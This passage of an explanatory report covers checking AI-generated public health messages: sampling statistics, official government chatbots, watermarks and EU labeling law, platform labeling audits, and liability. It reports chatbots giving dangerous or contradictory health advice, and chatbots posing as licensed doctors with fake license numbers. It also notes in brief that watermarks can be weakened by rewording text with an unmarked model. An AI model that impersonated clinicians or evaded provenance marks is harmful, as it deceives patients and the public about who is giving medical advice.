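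The sorting has to be accurate, because a high-risk message that goes into the low-risk group may get no human review. The diabetes text about taking medication with a snack looks like harmless lifestyle advice, and a program that searched for numbers and drug names would probably miss it. A department could reduce these mistakes by sorting by subject instead of message by message, so that anything about medication goes to an expert. The number of recipients matters too, since a mildly misleading sentence sent to half a million people can do more harm than a worse one sent to five.

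### What a random sample can show

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the messages and use it to judge the rest. This takes much less time, but even if the sample contains no errors, the unread messages could still contain many.

Suppose reviewers read 300 of a million messages and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all the messages contained an error, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the department can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%, which could still mean 10,000 messages with errors.

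When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of messages in it gives nearly the same answer. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

| Messages read, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Upper limit per million messages | Reading time at seven minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 35 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 350 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 3,500 hours |

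The true number of errors could be well below these limits, or even zero, but lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as much reading. By the same rule, even if the editor had found nothing wrong with the 60 drafts of folic acid tweets, nearly 50 of the 1,000 could have contained errors.

The calculation assumes reviewers notice every error in the messages they read. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of about 2%, or 20,000 messages in a million. A department needs to know how many inserted errors its reviewers catch before it can interpret a clean sample.

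A sample of the whole campaign can also miss a problem that affects one small group. Suppose 5,000 of the million messages are in Somali and all of them give the wrong dose. A random sample of 300 would have about a 22% chance of containing no Somali messages. The department could avoid this by sampling each language separately, but reviewers would have to read 6,000 messages to check 300 in each of 20 languages.

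Sampling is much better at detecting common errors than rare ones. If a faulty instruction put the wrong dose in 5% of messages, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. The department could then hold back the whole batch and correct the instruction, since correcting only the 15 messages would leave almost 50,000 wrong ones.

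The acceptable number of errors depends on how serious they are. A department might accept 10,000 messages with a misspelled street name, but not 10,000 that give a dangerous dose. High-risk messages therefore still need individual review or fixed wording.

The results of reviewing one batch of messages don't necessarily apply to the next. Harrison and colleagues warn that chatbot companies can update a model suddenly, and that an update can change the output even when the instructions stay the same. The safest approach is to generate the full batch, review a sample of it, and then send that same batch unchanged.

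### Official chatbots

A chatbot writes its answers after people ask their questions, so reviewers have no finished batch to sample before release. For example, a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 promoted realfood.gov, the US government's nutrition website. The site presents the administration's new dietary guidelines, and it invited visitors to ask Grok for "real answers about real food."

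Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) reports that the site sent visitors to the publicly available version of Grok. After the outlet asked, the site replaced the name "Grok" with "AI" but still sent people to the same chatbot. The White House, the health department and the agriculture department did not answer a question about what safeguards would keep the chatbot's answers accurate. The health department also used Grok to schedule and manage social media posts. Staff can review those posts before release, but they can't review the chatbot's answers before visitors see them.

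Journalists soon found bad answers. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* describes dangerous replies to deliberately provocative questions. *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* (Mullin, 2026) is more relevant to ordinary visitors, because it compared Grok's nutrition advice with the administration's own recommendations and found that some of the advice contradicted them. A contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong, but a parent who reached Grok through a government page could easily mistake its answer for official advice.

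Alyssa Moran, a nutrition policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought AI could offer convenient, cheap and personalized nutrition advice. But in STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*, she said the models needed much more testing before widespread public use, and certainly before a government promoted them.

There was already some reason for caution. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, including Grok. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The researchers chose five subjects on which misinformation is common, including nutrition, and the models were a year older than those available when the government promoted Grok, so the rate for realfood.gov visitors may have been lower. The government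 could have repeated the audit with the current version before the advertisement ran.

An agency can limit a chatbot's sources. America.gov, which the White House launched on September 29, 2026, is advertised as answering "only from official government sources," according to Gounder, who still found errors in its health answers. Her 37 questions were a useful spot check but could not establish a low error rate. Even if every answer had been correct and the questions had been a random sample of what visitors ask, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 8%, by the rule of three.

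A chatbot can also change after testers have approved it. The America.gov chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering certain political questions, although it still debunked some of his other claims, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, reports that the change came within hours of the launch. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that some users got answers while others got refusals.

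These reports concern political questions and don't show that the chatbot's health answers changed. But an operator could change its answers about vaccines just as quickly, and results from a test on the morning of the launch would then no longer apply to the product people were using. Testers therefore have to repeat their questions after every change and at regular intervals. They also have to ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

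For the riskiest questions, such as those about a child's dose or taking medicine during pregnancy, an agency can have its software return a fixed answer that an expert has approved, or refer the person to a nurse, instead of generating an answer. The software still has to recognize these questions, even when a parent misspells the drug's name. DeVerna and colleagues recommend treating all health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answering them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. That would exclude many unreliable pages, but the model could still misread the vetted sources.

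The WHO faces the same problem in more languages. It used chatbots to provide guidance and counter misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in April 2024 it launched S.A.R.A.H., a talking health assistant built on generative AI, in eight languages. The WHO called it a prototype and warned that its answers might not always be accurate. To show with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of answers in each language were wrong, reviewers would have to read 300 randomly chosen answers per language and find no errors. At seven minutes each, the 2,400 answers across all eight languages would take 280 hours, and reviewers would have to repeat the process whenever the model changed.

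## What can be done about messages published without a check?

Someone selling a fake cancer cure will skip any pre-release check, because correcting the claim would ruin the sale. A voluntary seal for checked messages wouldn't help much, because the seller could copy it. Platforms, fact-checkers and governments therefore have to deal with these messages, mostly after they are posted.

### How labels and watermarks work

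A platform can label a post as AI-made if the poster discloses it or if the file carries a machine-readable mark. One kind of mark is a signed record attached to the file. Many companies follow a standard for these records called Content Credentials, from the industry group C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). The record for a clip made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, names the tool and the company.

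The record of a file's origin is separate from the picture itself, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, does not copy it. The Washington Post uploaded a Sora clip to eight social platforms, and none of them kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube showed any sign that the clip was AI-generated, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the content itself, so it can remain after the attached record is gone. TikTok (2026) says it is testing invisible watermarks alongside Content Credentials.

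A text watermark works through the choice of words. In one well-known method, a secret rule splits the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favors one half. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text come from the favored halves, while in watermarked text the share might be 60%. Ordinary text reaches 60% by chance about 10% of the time in a 50-token post, so a high share there is weak evidence of a watermark. In a 200-token text, this happens only about 0.3% of the time.

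Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic will watermark text from future Claude models, as several other large developers are doing to comply with European Union (EU) law. The watermark won't be noticeable to readers and contains nothing that identifies the user or the chat. Critics objected that changing a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The folic acid post has 48 words. Many health posts are just as short, so watermarks will probably reveal little about them.

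Someone trying to deceive people can avoid the watermark by using an open-weight model that doesn't add one, or weaken it by having such a model reword the text. Even when a company marks its output, the public may have no way to check for the mark. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

Other detection programs look for signs of AI without needing a mark, but they work much less well outside the laboratory. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (Malkoç, 2026) cites a test of leading deepfake detectors on material from social media. Their scores for separating real content from fake were up to 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than on controlled collections.

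A mark shows where content came from, but not whether it is true. A label would appear on an accurate flu leaflet drafted by a model but not on a false garlic cure written by a person. Maldita.es examined a Facebook video in which a "Dr Alejandro Gómez" said four fruits starve cancer cells, and Gemini detected a SynthID watermark in it. The fact-checkers still had to check the evidence on fruit and cancer to establish that the claim was unsupported.

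### What EU law requires

China has required visible labels and hidden marks on all AI-generated content since September 2025, according to Malkoç. The EU's AI Act is narrower and divides the duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally.

| Who | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
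| Provider | Put machine-readable marks on generated content | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for systems already on the market) |
| Deployer | Visibly label deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Deployer | Disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, with an exception for reviewed text | August 2, 2026 |

These dates come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that the grace period for older systems ended on December 2, so all four duties now apply. A July 2026 amendment postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but it did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,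 whichever is higher.

A health department in the EU that publishes a model's flu advice must disclose that AI wrote it, because public health counts as a matter of public interest. Disclosure isn't required if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough. Automated review doesn't count either, so a department that relied only on an automated fact-check would have to label its posts.

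The exception also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after approval. If a nurse approves a vaccine post and a model then rewrites it for teenagers, the department has to review the new version or label it. If reviewers read only a sample of a campaign's posts, the unread ones would probably need labels too.

The duty covers only published text, which means text available to a fairly large and indefinite group of readers. A chatbot's answer to one user does not count as published, and a reminder written for one patient may not either. The duty therefore excludes some of the messages that are hardest to check in advance, although a chatbot's provider must still make sure users know they are talking to an AI.

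For images, audio and video, the Commission interprets "deepfake" more broadly than most people do. The term includes invented people who look realistic and could plausibly exist, so "Dr. Valentine" in surgical scrubs would probably need a label. It doesn't include talking mice in a cheese advertisement, and by the same reasoning it wouldn't include a cartoon broccoli that gives cancer advice.

People who use AI privately, like the father who shares a garlic cure, have no duty to label what they post. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional and must label them. But a seller who already ignores advertising law may ignore the labelling duty too, and regulators can't fine an anonymous account holder until they find them. A misleading advertisement is still illegal if it carries a label.

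DeVerna and colleagues describe labeling as a duty of platforms, but the AI Act places that duty on whoever uses the AI system. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms may take against serious risks.

### Laws on AI that poses as a doctor

California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using titles or wording that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

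Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Falsely Pose as Licensed Doctors in Pennsylvania*. The software-generated summary also reports that chatbots on five other websites claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave fake license numbers, but it doesn't explain how those sites relate to the suit.

Laws of this kind are practical to enforce because an official can look up a license number in minutes, without settling any scientific question about the advice. But they don't cover health advice from someone who never claims to be a physician, such as a monk who recommends cabbage.

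A doctor whose face or voice appears in a deepfake has fewer options than someone whose intimate images are published without consent. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove such images, including synthetic ones, within 48 hours, but Malkoç notes that no equivalent exists for health misinformation. The American Medical Association has proposed legal protection for clinicians' identities.

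### What platforms promise and what testers found

TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*, an older statement of its rules, prohibits false content that may cause significant harm, including medical misinformation, whatever the poster's intent. TikTok also requires people to label realistic AI-made content. According to C2PA, the company has labeled more than 3 billion pieces of content. In July 2026, it announced it would test better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI-generated spam about medicine, politics and finance, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*.

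In early 2026, Science Feedback found 18 TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors, and their videos generally had no AI labels. After Science Feedback contacted TikTok, the company said it had removed the accounts that broke its rule against impersonation. That rule protects real doctors such as Garth Davis but may not cover invented ones.

TikTok also told Science Feedback that it had found more than 98% of the harmful misinformation it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before anyone reported it. This percentage leaves out everything TikTok missed. If the company found 98 false videos itself, removed two more after complaints and never noticed another 900, its rate would still be 98%.

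In a more direct test for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

| Platform | Share of AI content labeled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
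| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the same five platforms labeled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. All except Instagram had improved by March. The posts were not specifically about health, but they should have been easy to label because they were made with tools from well-known companies that say they support marking. Someone trying to deceive people could pick a tool that doesn't mark its output, and would probably escape the labels more often.

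Some of the failures came from companies marking their files in different ways. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its image generator did not seem to add Content Credentials and used another kind of metadata instead. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of the generator's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Platforms could fix much of this by agreeing to read one another's marks.

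An earlier study by AI Forensics looked at posts that other people had made. About half of the TikTok search results with AI-generated images had an AI label. On Instagram, 23% did, but that is based on only 13 posts.

### Corrections after publication

Professional fact-checkers examine claims, publish their evidence and sometimes work with platforms that attach warnings to posts. In 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users, similar to Community Notes on X. Volunteers on X propose notes, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This rule makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but it can also leave a false post about vaccines without a note because the raters are too divided to agree on one.

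Fact-checking videos one at a time is slow. In its report on Facebook health accounts, Maldita.es links to 11 fact-checks of their cancer claims that it published over three days in September 2026. At that pace, checking the 96,400 videos on the YouTube channels it had listed would take about 72 years if every video made a different claim. Many videos repeat the same claims, so one article on fruit and cancer can cover many of them if the platform matches it to each copy.

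Corrections also come late. Malkoç argues that even a 48-hour deadline for removal would miss most of a false post's spread, and cites research showing that false news travels faster than true news on social networks. If a video got 80% of its views in the first two days, a correction added after that could reach at most the other 20%. But some videos gain views over a much longer period. The "Dr. Richard Ben" video about cancer collected its 430,000 views over almost three months, so a note added in the second week might still have reached many of its viewers.

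To judge how well notes and fact-checks work for health posts, researchers would need to know what share of false posts are corrected and what share of those posts' views come after the correction. A platform could calculate the second figure from its own logs.

Deleting a post does not correct the people who have already seen it, and it can make the poster look like a victim of censorship. Malkoç suggests replacing a deepfake with a correction from the real doctor and keeping the existing links, so that people who follow a friend's link to the false advice find the doctor's statement instead. Nobody has tested this, and Malkoç expects problems with privacy, regulation and legal liability. The platform would also have to be sure that the video was fake, since a mistake would attribute to someone a statement they did not make.

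### Records and harm reports

DeVerna and colleagues focus on harm that outsiders can't see. They recommend giving people a legal right to the records of their own health conversations with AI systems, like the right patients in many countries have to their medical records. In the bromide case, a transcript would have shown what ChatGPT told the man.

Another proposal is a reporting system like the one for side effects of medicines. A doctor who sees one patient with a strange reaction to a drug can't tell whether the drug caused it, but 50 similar reports from different hospitals may reveal a pattern. AI companies would add the cases they flag internally and disclose how their models handle health questions.

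These reports could help a company find a recurring error, such as a wrong dose for one drug, but they would not give an error rate, because many cases would go unreported. A company also has little reason to report its own failures. DeVerna and colleagues therefore want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems the public uses, in every language those systems serve. They also say any new law should plan for poor compliance, because platforms have fallen short of the EU's access rules.

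All of this creates a privacy problem, because health chats can reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or an HIV diagnosis, and the US privacy rules for medical records mostly don't cover ordinary chatbots. A company can give people their old conversations only if it has kept them, and anything it keeps may leak. Letting users decide whether to save and share a conversation would reduce this risk, but an embarrassed user might delete a conversation that caused harm.

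### Vetting and liability

DeVerna and colleagues also recommend that platforms withhold AI-generated health content from wide distribution until experts have vetted it. If experts checked the 96,400 YouTube videos at seven minutes each, the speed of the pharmacists who checked GPT-4o's advice, the work would take about 11,000 hours, or roughly six years for one person. A company of Google's size could afford that. Vetting everything would cost far more, and the platform would first have to identify which posts were AI-made, which the label tests suggest it often can't do. Vetting would also delay legitimate senders, so a health department might need an exemption for urgent warnings, such as one about contaminated water.

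One proposal would extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. In the United States, it would also remove any protection these chatbots have under Section 230, a law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Whether the law covers chatbots is unsettled, partly because the user's question shapes the chatbot's answer.

In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI Overviews. The court treated these AI summaries as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite sources. It also rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned damage to reputations, but the same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's health advice.

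Liability would give companies a strong reason to fix dangerous answers. It could also make them refuse health questions or answer so cautiously that the advice is useless, which would hurt people who can't afford a doctor. And liability works only against defendants a court can reach, so an anonymous seller running a modified open-weight model at home has much less to fear from a malpractice rule than OpenAI or Google does.

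### Identity checks

Malkoç proposes that platforms verify any account that uses a physician's identity for health content. Doctors could also cryptographically sign their genuine videos so that platforms could distinguish them from imitations. These checks are needed because people are poor at noticing imitations. In one study Malkoç cites, listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same as the real person's about 80% of the time.

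These checks would work best against deepfakes of known doctors. They would miss most of the Instagram characters, who didn't claim to be physicians, and any real doctor who posts false claims.

Malkoç therefore also recommends looking at groups of accounts. Platforms could score accounts by age, engagement and consistency of content, and share warnings about coordinated campaigns. This could expose, for example, 20 new accounts that promote the same supplement with different invented experts. But new patient groups also have young accounts and post similar messages, so people would have to review the results. Moderators who know the local language are scarcest in poorer countries, where Malkoç expects the most damage.

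Identity checks create problems for honest users too. A nurse who criticizes her hospital under a pseudonym might have to give a platform her real name, which could leak. Platforms would also need to confirm licenses from many countries. They could limit both problems by checking only accounts that claim a medical qualification and by confirming the license without publishing the name.

### Free speech and disputed science

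Removing a post for being false raises harder questions than labeling it or checking its author's license, because someone has to decide what is true. In the United States, the Constitution protects much false speech, although the government can act against fraud and misleading advertising. Platforms may set stricter rules, but they can make mistakes on a very large scale.

A platform may have to decide whether to remove a post before the science is settled. In early 2020, a platform that removed every post contradicting official advice could have removed correct warnings that COVID-19 spread through the air. Authorities can also disagree, as they now do on vaccines and autism, and platforms would have to choose between them. Governments could use a broad ban on health misinformation against critics of their health policies.

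A narrower rule would avoid many of these cases. A platform could remove only deepfakes of real doctors, fake licenses and clearly dangerous advice, such as replacing insulin with cinnamon and vinegar. It could leave posts with disputed claims up and add a note that describes the evidence and gives its date.
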